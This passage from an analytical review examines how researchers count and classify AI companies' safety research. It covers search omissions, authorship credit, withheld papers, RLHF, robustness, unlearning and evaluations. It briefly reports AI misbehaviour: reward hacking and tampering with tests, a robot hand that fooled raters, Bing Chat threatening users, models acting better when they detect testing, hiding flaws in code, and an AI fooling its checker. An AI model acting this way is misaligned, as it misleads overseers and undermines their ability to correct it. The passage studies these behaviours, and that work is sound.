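Delaney replied that most of the papers Conmy listed had no search term in the title and no link on the company's website. He agreed this was a limitation but declined to add the papers, because that would be ad hoc and would treat the companies inconsistently. His worry is reasonable, since adding whatever readers send in favors the company with the most attentive readers. But a reviewer could instead use the missed papers to improve the search, for example by adding "sparse autoencoder" to the list of terms, and then run the new search for all three companies.

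Conmy also thought the reviewers had interpreted some categories more broadly than others. In his view, they had counted almost any paper on adjusting a trained model as "enhancing human feedback" if it mentioned aligning something. He wrote that if they interpreted interpretability as broadly, they should also include *Patchscopes* (2024), on inspecting a language model's internal representations, and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023).

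These omissions affect a conclusion about Anthropic. Before the correction, Anthropic had 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the focus on interpretability might reflect the company's values and history more than general commercial incentives. Adding all five of Conmy's papers would lower Anthropic's share from 71% to 55%. Anthropic would still have the most interpretability papers, but the focus would look less specific to one company.

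### What a company calls a paper

Conmy's list also included two DeepMind blog posts, which he considered similar in standard to Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", a series of short interpretability reports. The review had counted the Anthropic reports but not the DeepMind posts. Delaney said that Anthropic's website linked to its updates as papers, and that he was comfortable deferring to each company on what counts as a paper, even if DeepMind applied a stricter standard.

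With this approach, the reviewer doesn't have to grade every informal report, and someone else can repeat the procedure. But it brings back the company's own label at the collection stage, after the reviewers had decided to judge relevance for themselves. Two teams can write up similar experiments at similar length, and only one will get credit. A reviewer who doesn't want to decide such cases could count formal papers and shorter reports separately for every company, so that readers can see how much of a difference between companies comes from the shorter reports.

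### Why multi-agent safety came out at zero

The same search rules produced the zero for multi-agent safety. They excluded relevant DeepMind papers that had an outside first author, no link on DeepMind's website, or a title, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", that contains none of the search terms. DeepMind's game theory and multi-agent team doesn't describe its work in terms of safety or large-scale risks, so its members had little reason to use the search terms.

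Delaney and colleagues also note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research relevant to multi-agent safety. No search for papers could find this sign of interest. It doesn't show that either company does much of this research, but it makes a complete lack of interest unlikely.

A reviewer can roughly estimate how many papers a search has missed by comparing two searches. If one search finds n₁ papers, another finds n₂, and m papers appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Suppose a search of company websites finds 50 papers, a search of arXiv finds 40, and 25 are in both. The reviewer has 65 different papers, but the estimated total is 80, so about 15 are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. But a paper with an obvious safety title is easier to find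 on arXiv and may also be more likely to appear on a company's safety page. If so, both searches will tend to miss the same papers, and the true number missing will be higher than the estimate.

### Lists made by hand

Instead of improving the search, someone who knows the field can compile the list. Stein-Perlman did this for 2023 and 2024, objecting that counting papers ignores their quality and can miss valuable research in other forms. The list started partly from the spreadsheet by Delaney and colleagues, but it is more selective, focuses on risks to humanity's survival, and includes work that isn't a paper. Stein-Perlman had hoped to have safety researchers score each entry to compare companies by quality as well as quantity, but gave up, mainly because finding scorers seemed too hard.

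A knowledgeable compiler won't overlook *The Hydra Effect* because of its title, but the compiler's choices are harder for others to repeat. Stein-Perlman warned that the list was unreliable, had an unclear and somewhat inconsistent boundary, and mostly ignored collaborations between companies and outside researchers. Arb Research, a research consultancy, later compiled a wider review of safety papers and blog posts by hand and asked readers to report omissions. Arb tried to include early-stage work that is hard to describe, but admitted that the review mostly captured "legible work on legible problems".

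A hand-made list seems most useful as a check on a search. The reviewer can see what share of the listed papers the search finds and which areas it covers poorly, without having to accept the compiler's judgement on every borderline case.

### Counting a company's posts by title

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected everything on the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and on DeepMind's publications page, which gave 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. He then calculated what share of each company's output was about safety. Because he started from the full list instead of searching for safety papers, a missing keyword couldn't exclude a paper.

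The title still mattered because Finke gave a Gemini language model only the titles. For each title, the model estimated the probability that the subject was safety, capabilities or something else, and Finke rounded the safety probability to 0 or 1. If the model gives a title a 45% chance of being about safety, 35% capabilities and 20% other, safety is the most likely subject, but the title doesn't count as safety because 45% rounds to 0. Ten such titles would give a safety total of 0 with rounding and 4.5 if the probabilities were added up instead. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share changed over time.

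He found a clear fall at Anthropic, a rise at OpenAI and a slight rise at DeepMind. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging by current output alone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that the people at Anthropic who work on capabilities and products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, had begun to post more.

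A reader pointed out that Finke's search had left out a separate alignment website, the only place where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. The reader used a language model to list 15 examples, including work on hidden goals, honesty and "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up traits from another through seemingly unrelated data. One entry, for announcements of a fellowship programme, is not research, but 15 is still a lot next to a total of 86 for five years. If Anthropic's main blog had 30 posts in a year and 10 were about safety, adding 15 safety posts from the other site would raise the safety share from 33% to 56%.

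The missing website could therefore explain some or all of the decline if Anthropic put a growing share of its safety work there. Nobody can tell without adding the posts and redoing the analysis. Finke accepted the point and said he would probably need to make a second version.

Another reader objected to the comparison between companies because DeepMind publishes a good deal of scientific research that has little to do with Gemini, its main language model. Finke includes these papers in the denominator, so they lower DeepMind's safety share even if the company devotes as large a share of its language model research to safety as the others do.

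The same reader raised the more basic problem that companies publish little of the research that improves their best models. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader replied that they rarely publish them at all. If the reader is right, safety makes up a larger share of every company's published research than of its total research effort.

The two problems push DeepMind's figure in opposite directions. A hypothetical company has 100 safety projects and 400 capabilities projects on language models, so 20% of this work is about safety. If it publishes 60% of the safety projects and 10% of the capabilities projects, it has 60 safety papers and 40 capabilities papers, for a published safety share of 60%. If it also publishes 200 papers on biology and physics, the share drops to 60 out of 300, or 20%. The errors cancel out in this example,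 but a reviewer who saw only the 300 papers couldn't know that.

Finke thought the biggest fault in his figures was that they counted every item equally. An entry in a paper index means something different from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seemed to have a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic. The figures may fairly describe what each company chooses to show on one part of its website, but they are much weaker evidence of where its researchers spend their time.

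### Credit for work with outside authors

A paper may list affiliations with several institutions, so a reviewer needs a rule for crediting it. A public tracker of conference papers, released in 2026, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its makers collected all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. They used a DeepSeek language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research.

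| Conference year | Share classed as safety | Number classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

To find out who did the work, the makers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked each match and chose the organisation that appeared to have led the paper. A company got this credit only if its own authors led the work, so one DeepMind author on a university team was not enough.

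Google DeepMind has 42 papers if each paper is credited only to its leading organisation, and 107 if any affiliation counts. Other organisations led the remaining 65, or 61% of the 107. DeepMind, OpenAI (74 papers) and Anthropic (51) are the top three when any affiliation counts. DeepMind falls to third when only the leading organisation counts, behind MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors (48), and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46).

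A funder can use the 107, which includes every one of these papers that DeepMind researchers worked on, to judge whether the company has any expertise in an area. The 42 is a better guide to what DeepMind itself chose to pursue. A reviewer looking for neglected areas could use both, because an area with no papers under either rule is a stronger candidate than one where DeepMind researchers often join projects that others lead.

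The tracker's rule for leadership also favours training programmes. It credits a paper to MATS or a similar programme even when the programme appears only in the acknowledgements, so MATS may get credit for a fellow's paper that a DeepMind employee supervised. The makers say they were deliberately lenient in assigning papers to non-corporate organisations, but not to companies, and that Mila was therefore credited with some papers its members had only co-written or mentored.

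The tracker's search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. It misses more by covering only conferences, because much safety work appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports or blog posts. The tracker is a good source on how quickly safety research has grown within mainstream machine learning, but a poor one on a company that publishes mostly on its own website.

Counting only papers led by company researchers has a similar effect in a study by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his team. 许 (2026) describes the study in a Chinese news report, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). The team looked at 317 private AI companies worth over a billion dollars and counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author (the person who handles questions about it). More than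 half of the companies had no such papers. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more. The study did not track blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals, so it measures their part in the formal literature and is a poor measure of how much research they share.

### Which parts of Google count

Even a simple rule for crediting papers to a company requires deciding which groups belong to it. DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another AI group at Google, in April 2023 to become Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues count only DeepMind's papers before that date and the merged organisation's papers afterwards. Strauss and colleagues combine "Google" and "DeepMind" for the whole period. A Google Brain paper from 2022 would therefore count towards Google DeepMind in Strauss and colleagues' review but not in Delaney and colleagues',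 as would a paper from the parts of Google that stayed outside the merger.

This may largely explain why Google DeepMind dominates Strauss and colleagues' data. After they divide credit for each paper among its authors, Google DeepMind has 969 papers on generative AI, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. These figures cover all generative AI research, not just safety.

Coverage also differs by company. Strauss and colleagues took most of their data from OpenAlex, an open database of research, which contained no Anthropic papers. To make up for this, they collected papers from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites and added Delaney and colleagues' data on both companies. That was sensible, but it means the two reviews are not independent. If both find few Anthropic papers in some area, that may be partly because both missed the same papers.

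Their data also seem to lack the InstructGPT paper. They had OpenAI's announcement, but no citation information for it. The paper had about 13,000 citations, and all the OpenAI papers in their data had 17,709 combined, so including it would have raised the company's total by nearly three quarters. One missing paper can change a company's citation count much more than its paper count.

### How little the counts cover Meta

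These reviews provide the least information about Meta. Delaney and colleagues left it out because they considered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI the leading developers of advanced AI, although they acknowledged that Meta would qualify by some criteria. Finke left out Meta and other companies because he considered them less important than the ones he covered and found no equally convenient collection of their publications.

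Strauss and colleagues include Meta but did not collect papers from its website, and they warn that this probably understates the research impact of companies. They credit Meta with 64 generative AI papers in just over five years, a fifteenth of Google DeepMind's total. The missing website probably does not fully explain the low count, because they did not search Microsoft's website either and still found 369 papers. The database may list many of Meta's papers under another name. The company was called Facebook until 2021, and Strauss and colleagues looked up each institution by its identifier in a registry. A reviewer could test this by checking which institution the database gives for a few dozen known Meta papers.

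Other sources do point to safety research at Meta. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credits the company with regularly publishing such research and developing safety tools such as Llama Guard. It also notes that Meta reported testing Llama 3.3 for risks involving cybersecurity, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. This shows that the work exists, but not how much there is or which areas it covers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list Meta among the labs to search, along with separate entries for DeepMind and Google Research, so a broader search is clearly feasible. For now, a claim that "frontier companies" neglect some area is usually based on three companies and may not hold for Meta.

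### Research that companies hold back

A search cannot find papers that a company has not released, and Google DeepMind has made its release rules stricter. The Financial Times reported the change in April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, which was meant to keep competitors from benefiting.

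If a company starts to embargo papers for six months, its count dips for about six months and then recovers as the delayed papers begin to come out. A reviewer whose period ends during the dip may mistake it for a loss of interest. Papers that the company never releases lower the count permanently, possibly more in some areas than in others. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Such work could include safety evaluation results, so a low count in that area may partly reflect what the company was willing to reveal.

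Strauss and colleagues found fewer generative AI publications in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may have been publishing less for competitive reasons, and that its work on Gemini moved it away from pure research. But publications also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't have the same commercial reasons for secrecy, so some of the fall may come from the data, for instance if the database was slow to add recent papers. The steeper drop at DeepMind is better evidence of a change in company policy than the overall decline.

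Outside researchers' work can't always make up for missing company papers. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what external evaluators of their models can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A reviewer who adds evaluators' reports may therefore be drawing on work that the same companies had a chance to restrict.

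## RLHF and other training on human preferences

Many of the papers that are hardest to classify are about training on human preferences. Delaney and colleagues put 31 of their 80 papers in this area, more than in any other, so including or excluding such papers can change a company's whole portfolio. RLHF began as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down, but it is now a normal step in making a chatbot.

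### How RLHF works

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. The InstructGPT team followed the same steps.

1. Collect comparisons. People look at several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons, because it settles the order of every pair.

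2. Fit a reward model. This model gives each answer a number, r, and predicts the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A over B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made more probable.

3. Train against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without some restraint, language models often drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

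r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the current model is ten times as likely as the starting model to write the answer, the penalty is about 2.3β.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes direct preference optimization, a newer method that uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A reviewer should treat it like RLHF because it can serve the same purposes.

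### One procedure for helpfulness and harmlessness

Nothing in these formulas refers to safety. The reward stands for whatever the developers told people to look for.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used RLHF for both aims. Crowdworkers compared some answers for helpfulness. Separately, they tried to provoke harmful answers and compared those for harmlessness. A model trained on both sets of comparisons was significantly more harmless than one trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone. The training also improved results on almost all of the team's language tests, so a paper with "harmless" in its title can also report a gain in capabilities.

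*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives a starker example. It includes instructions for a language model that judges answers. In one task, the model decides whether an answer is offensive or would help with a dangerous act. In another, it predicts which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote. The name of the method alone doesn't show which of these a project is about.

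Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training and left the harder design decisions for later. In the final evaluation, they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

### What InstructGPT achieved

In the clearest result, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

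InstructGPT produced 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic. The model had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The InstructGPT paper concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers' tasks, improving alignment was then a better investment than training larger models. At first the training lowered scores on several public language tests, a loss the paper called an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training text recovered most of it. The paper treated the tax as partly a safety concern, because developers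 may not bother with alignment if it makes a model worse at its job. On this view, a method's commercial appeal is part of the case for counting it as safety research, so its commercial appeal and its safety value are hard to separate.

### The argument over RLHF

The case for counting RLHF as safety research starts from its original purpose, which was to teach AI systems goals that are hard to specify. People who would struggle to write a formula for a good backflip can still say which of two video clips looks more like one. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that an AI system could learn simulated robot tasks and video games from such judgements. Casper and colleagues accept that RLHF lets people convey goals without specifying them by hand. It can also reduce reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want.

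Later methods for supervising AI build on the components of RLHF. Casper and colleagues quote Christiano's 2023 description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder alignment problems. Defenders of the early research add that many people had doubted whether training on expensive human judgements was practical, and that it is difficult to study how a method fails before anyone has built it. OpenAI later used RLHF to train models to summarise whole books, a task whose results people struggle to check.

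The main argument against counting RLHF as safety research is that it made chatbots commercially viable. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its release in November 2022. Critics think RLHF gave companies enough control over what chatbots said to risk releasing them, and that the investment that followed brought dangerous capabilities closer. Defenders reply that training chatbots to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, that much of ChatGPT's success came from its free and convenient interface, and that somebody would soon have developed RLHF anyway.

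Neither side has much direct evidence. Critics pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users soon after its launch in 2023. Some observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, training without RLHF seems to have failed commercially in this case, but Microsoft may also have used poor training data.

Another objection is that RLHF leaves the deeper problems unsolved. Casper and colleagues call a problem "tractable" if better RLHF could deal with it, and "fundamental" if a full solution would need some other method. Careless raters are a tractable problem, but people's inability to reliably judge difficult work is a fundamental one. In one experiment, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Appearances can also mislead raters. When researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic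 hand to grasp an object, it learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because the raters saw flat images and couldn't tell this from a real grasp.

Comparisons lose information even when raters are honest and attentive. Suppose a rater always values option A at 1, and values option B at 10 on 40% of occasions and at 0 on the rest. B is worth 4 on average, but the rater prefers A 60% of the time, so a system that learns from the comparisons will favour A.

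The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* extends the criticism to proposed successors, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, on the grounds that they all reward claims people find convincing, whether or not they are true. This would weaken the case in favour, because a "basic solution" is worth less if the methods built on it share its main flaw. Supporters of debate hope that an opposing system will expose false claims, and experiments can test whether it does.

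Classifying these papers probably doesn't require settling whether RLHF has done more good than harm. A method can reduce some harms without solving alignment, so RLHF's limits are a poor reason to exclude every paper about it. But the commercial argument shows why improving RLHF shouldn't be enough to make a paper safety research. Many defenders of the early work would accept that, as long as a paper could still qualify by addressing a particular failure.

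### What has changed since

The argument from basic solutions was much stronger in 2017 than it is for a new paper. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as "widely adopted" and sets out a standard sequence of steps. Preference training is now routine product work, and developers no longer need a paper to convince them that it's possible, so a new paper has to contribute something else to count as safety research.

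Companies have also come to rely more on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in which a program checks whether a mathematics solution is correct or code passes its tests, instead of people judging which answer they prefer. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach widely known with its R1 model in January 2025. Companies use it mainly to improve reasoning and programming, so most papers about it are capabilities research. But a model may learn to pass a test by tampering with it, and a paper on preventing that can reasonably count as safety research. A reviewer who admits reinforcement learning papers in general, because RLHF papers used to count, will include many capabilities papers.

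### A very broad category

Delaney and colleagues put all of this area under "enhancing human feedback", which they define as improving the use of human preference data to train systems whose decisions people would approve of if they knew all the relevant details. The category covers RLHF, debate, training in which an AI system does the rating, and iterated distillation and amplification. In the last of these, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, developers train a stronger system to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats.

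These methods are grouped together because they all bear on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily evaluate. But companies have very different incentives to pursue them. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that bring quick benefits, such as RLHF, and to do less on speculative ones such as debate. The total of 31 papers doesn't show this difference. A funder might see that this is the best-covered area in the review and turn to other areas, even if hardly any of the papers were about debate.

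Conmy complained that this category included almost any paper that mentioned aligning a model, but got no answer. Delaney's replies under Stein-Perlman's post were about the missing papers and individual classifications.

Conmy probably exaggerated, but the worry is reasonable because "alignment" has become a common word for adjusting a model to people's preferences. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes its work as "sample-efficient alignment", meaning that it needs fewer human judgements. A reviewer who relies on the word "alignment" would count the paper as safety research regardless of what the judgements were about.

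### Four papers under four rules

That paper is a useful test case alongside InstructGPT and two others that Delaney and colleagues cite as examples of work on human feedback.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A model judged answers against a written list of principles, the "constitution", while people still compared answers for helpfulness. One stated aim was to find ways of supervising AI that would keep working as models improve.

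For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers used a much less capable model to supervise a more capable one, as a stand-in for people supervising future AI systems that outperform them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the stronger model can outperform its teacher. It also found that the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective, and that too much training can make the stronger model overfit to the teacher's judgements.

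Asghari and colleagues wanted to get more out of each comparison. Developers usually collect all the comparisons first and then train, but this algorithm updates the reward model and the language model as comparisons arrive. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, 100 small networks predict which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the algorithm requests a judgement on the pair where their predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the results of the usual approach with 200,000. The judgements came from a reward model that Google had based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The paper also gives a figure of a 1,000-fold gain, but this is an extrapolation to a million comparisons.

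The table applies the four kinds of inclusion rule. The topic rule here covers any paper on training with human preferences or a substitute for them, and the motive rule is the strict one from Riedel and Deibel's bibliography.

| Paper | Topic | Motive | Effect | Company's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Yes | No: customers wanted it anyway | Depends on how one measures capability | Yes |
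| *Constitutional AI* | Yes | Arguable: it also helps to sell an assistant | Probably: it makes a helpful model less harmful | Yes |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Yes | No | No: no separate measure of safety | No: it comes from the "Efficient Agent Team" |

Whether InstructGPT passes the effect rule depends on what counts as capability. If capability means scores on public language tests, the paper passes, because the model invented facts less often while those scores fell slightly or stayed level. If it includes conversing in the way people prefer, the largest gain was in capability. Ren and colleagues' findings support the second reading, since scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of this kind of conversation, correlated closely with general capability.

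The motive rule also doesn't clearly exclude InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues point out that companies often train models on human data to suit a particular product, but say their own purpose was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. A rule based on stated aims would count the paper as safety research, though Riedel and Deibel's stricter rule probably excludes it.

The effect rule seems badly suited to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision*. The experiment succeeds when a capable model performs better despite poor supervision, so any measure of success will look like a measure of capability. The motive rule gives the more sensible answer, because the experiment is designed to imitate a specific safety problem.

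It seems right to leave Asghari and colleagues' paper out of the safety category until someone shows a safety benefit. One sentence calls efficient exploration a cornerstone of the path to "safe artificial superintelligence", but the prompts cover subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and the main measure is how often a judge prefers the new model's answers. Cheaper comparisons could leave developers with more money for careful judgements about harm, but developers could equally spend the savings on making a model more pleasant to use.

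### Dividing the category

A reviewer can divide the papers in this area into four groups by main result and decide on each group separately.

- Oversight of tasks people cannot judge. These papers test ways to supervise a system when the raters lack the knowledge or time to evaluate its work, or when it outperforms them. Debate, iterated amplification and weak-to-strong generalization belong here.
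- Harmlessness training. The main result is that a model gives fewer harmful answers or becomes better at refusing dangerous requests. *Constitutional AI* fits, with oversight as a secondary subject.
- General instruction following. The main result is that people prefer the answers or that the model does what they ask more often. InstructGPT belongs here despite its safety results, because the preference ratings were its main measure.
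- Training efficiency. The method reaches a similar result with fewer comparisons, less computation or a simpler algorithm. Asghari and colleagues' paper belongs here, as do most papers on parameter-efficient RLHF.

It's better to sort papers by what the researchers measured than by their introductions, since almost any introduction can mention safety. A paper with two main results, such as the one by Bai and colleagues, can be placed in a secondary group as well. An efficiency paper should move to harmlessness training if it shows that the same number of comparisons produces a less harmful model.

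Under a narrow definition of safety research, the first group counts and the third and fourth don't. Within the second, a reviewer concerned only with large-scale harm might include training a model to refuse help with biological weapons but leave out training it to avoid insults. A broader definition would include the whole second group and perhaps the third. Under either definition, publishing the four subtotals makes the result more useful. If a company has 12 papers on human feedback and 8 of them are about efficiency, a funder interested in oversight needs to know that at most 4 are relevant.

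## Robustness work and model evaluations

Delaney and colleagues counted ten papers on robustness and nine on safety evaluations, out of 80. With totals this small, reclassifying a handful of papers can create or remove an apparent gap. This is easy to do because both terms are broad. Researchers use "robustness" both for an image classifier that works in fog and for a chatbot that refuses to help build a weapon, and almost every machine learning paper includes some "evaluation".

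### Three kinds of robustness

Robustness can mean reliability on inputs unlike the training data, when nobody is attacking the system. Delaney and colleagues give the example of face recognition, which is less accurate for people of colour because the training data contain too few of their faces. Another of their examples is a driverless car that misses an unusually shaped stop sign.

Robustness can also mean that a narrow model, such as an image classifier, withstands inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. Most papers on adversarial examples are about this kind of robustness. The harm from an error depends on what the model is used for, since a misread road sign could kill someone while a mislabelled holiday photograph hardly matters.

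For general models such as chatbots, robustness often means resistance to misuse. A user who gets past a model's refusals might obtain help with a biological weapon. An unreliable face recognition system does harm through its errors, but a chatbot can do harm by answering such a request accurately, and a more capable model would give more dangerous help.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They exclude harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, since ordinary accuracy and robustness tests already cover it. But they want developers to test whether a model resists malicious users who try to access its dangerous abilities.

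The table compares how three inclusion rules treat each kind of robustness. The third rule is Riedel and Deibel's rule on transformative AI, which Alex and colleagues reproduce.

| Kind of robustness | Delaney and colleagues | Silva and Oduro | Riedel and Deibel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on unfamiliar data | Safety, if relevant to large-scale risks | Reliability, for narrow models | Usually excluded |
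| Altered inputs to narrow models | Safety, if relevant to large-scale risks | Reliability | Usually excluded |
| Misuse of general models | Safety | Safety | Safety only if concern about transformative AI motivated the work |

Delaney and colleagues' examples are broader than their inclusion rule. A paper on face recognition fits their description of robustness, but probably has too little to do with large-scale accidents or misuse to qualify for their dataset. Anyone who borrows their categories should therefore apply an inclusion rule before sorting papers, or the robustness category will include many papers that Delaney and colleagues would have left out.

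The best argument for counting work on narrow models is that the methods may carry over to general ones. Researchers have used adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) on both image classifiers and language models. But almost any machine learning method might be useful for safety, so this argument would count far too many papers as safety research. A reviewer can ask instead whether the researchers tried the method on a general model. Reliability on unfamiliar data may also improve without special effort, as Ren and colleagues' result for difficult natural photographs suggests.

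Companies have commercial reasons to work on robustness too. Delaney and colleagues expect it to open up markets such as surgical robots and driverless cars, where customers and regulators demand very high reliability, even if a more cautious system sometimes has lower peak performance. A funder looking for work that companies will neglect therefore has little reason to count robustness work as safety research.

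Some robustness research matters even to people who care only about very advanced AI. Many plans for controlling such systems rely on one AI to check another's work, and the check fails if the AI being checked can fool the checker. A paper on making the checker harder to fool could pass even Riedel and Deibel's rule.

Robustness remains a large area even when narrow models are put in a separate class. Silva and Oduro separated them and still had 549 papers, a quarter of their safety total, in their group for the robustness of language models and agents. Of these, 422 were about red-teaming, which means looking for ways to make a model misbehave.

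### The parallel with unlearning

Unlearning raises the same question of whether to classify a paper by its method or by the harm it addresses. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, because the European Union gives people a right to have their personal data erased and companies would rather not retrain a whole model for each request. Researchers later tried to remove dangerous knowledge too. In a 2024 experiment that Delaney and colleagues describe, researchers found where a model represented certain dangerous concepts and disrupted those representations. The model's score on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity fell almost to the level of random guessing, with little loss on ordinary benchmarks.

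Delaney and colleagues count work on removing hazardous knowledge from models as safety research but leave out work on personal data, though the technical problem is much the same. In both cases, researchers want to remove selected information from a trained model without damaging the rest, and then have to check that it is gone.

However, one person's data may be a small, identifiable part of the training set, while knowledge about pathogens is spread over many texts, and a model may be able to infer missing facts from harmless ones. A method that removes personal data may therefore fail to remove knowledge about pathogens. This supports Delaney and colleagues' decision to separate the two, as long as reviewers classify each paper by what the researchers tried to remove. If researchers tested a general method on both kinds of information, the paper should count as safety research.

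More than a thousand teams entered Google DeepMind's competition for new unlearning methods. This shows that many people want to work on unlearning, but not that they want to use it to remove dangerous knowledge.

### What an evaluation measures

A capability benchmark measures how well a model does tasks that people want done, such as solving mathematics problems. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would enable serious harm. A third kind of test, which Shevlane and colleagues call an alignment evaluation, examines whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully.

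Researchers can run different kinds of evaluation within one subject. In computer security, a capability benchmark might measure how well a model repairs faulty programs. A dangerous-capability evaluation might test whether it can break into a test network without help. A test of tendencies might check whether it agrees to attack someone when a user asks, or hides a flaw in code it is supposed to be improving.

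Shevlane and colleagues are concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They list nine kinds of dangerous capability. Some, such as acquiring weapons, are plainly dangerous, but others, such as long-term planning and making AI developers much more productive, would be selling points in a product. Their entry on political strategy mentions scoring highly in forecasting competitions. A reviewer therefore can't recognise a dangerous-capability evaluation just from the ability it measures.

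Tendencies are harder to test than abilities. A model's statement that it wouldn't mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown. A model may also behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. So a developer needs results from many different situations, and preferably evidence from the model's internal workings.

### Why dangerous-capability evaluations are dual-use

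Evaluators have to bring out a model's full ability to find out what it can do. A test with poor instructions will underestimate what a determined user could achieve, so evaluators rewrite the instructions, give the model extra training or connect it to software tools. Any of these can make the model better at the task. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance considerably. An evaluator who discovered such a technique while testing for danger would also have found a way to improve the product.

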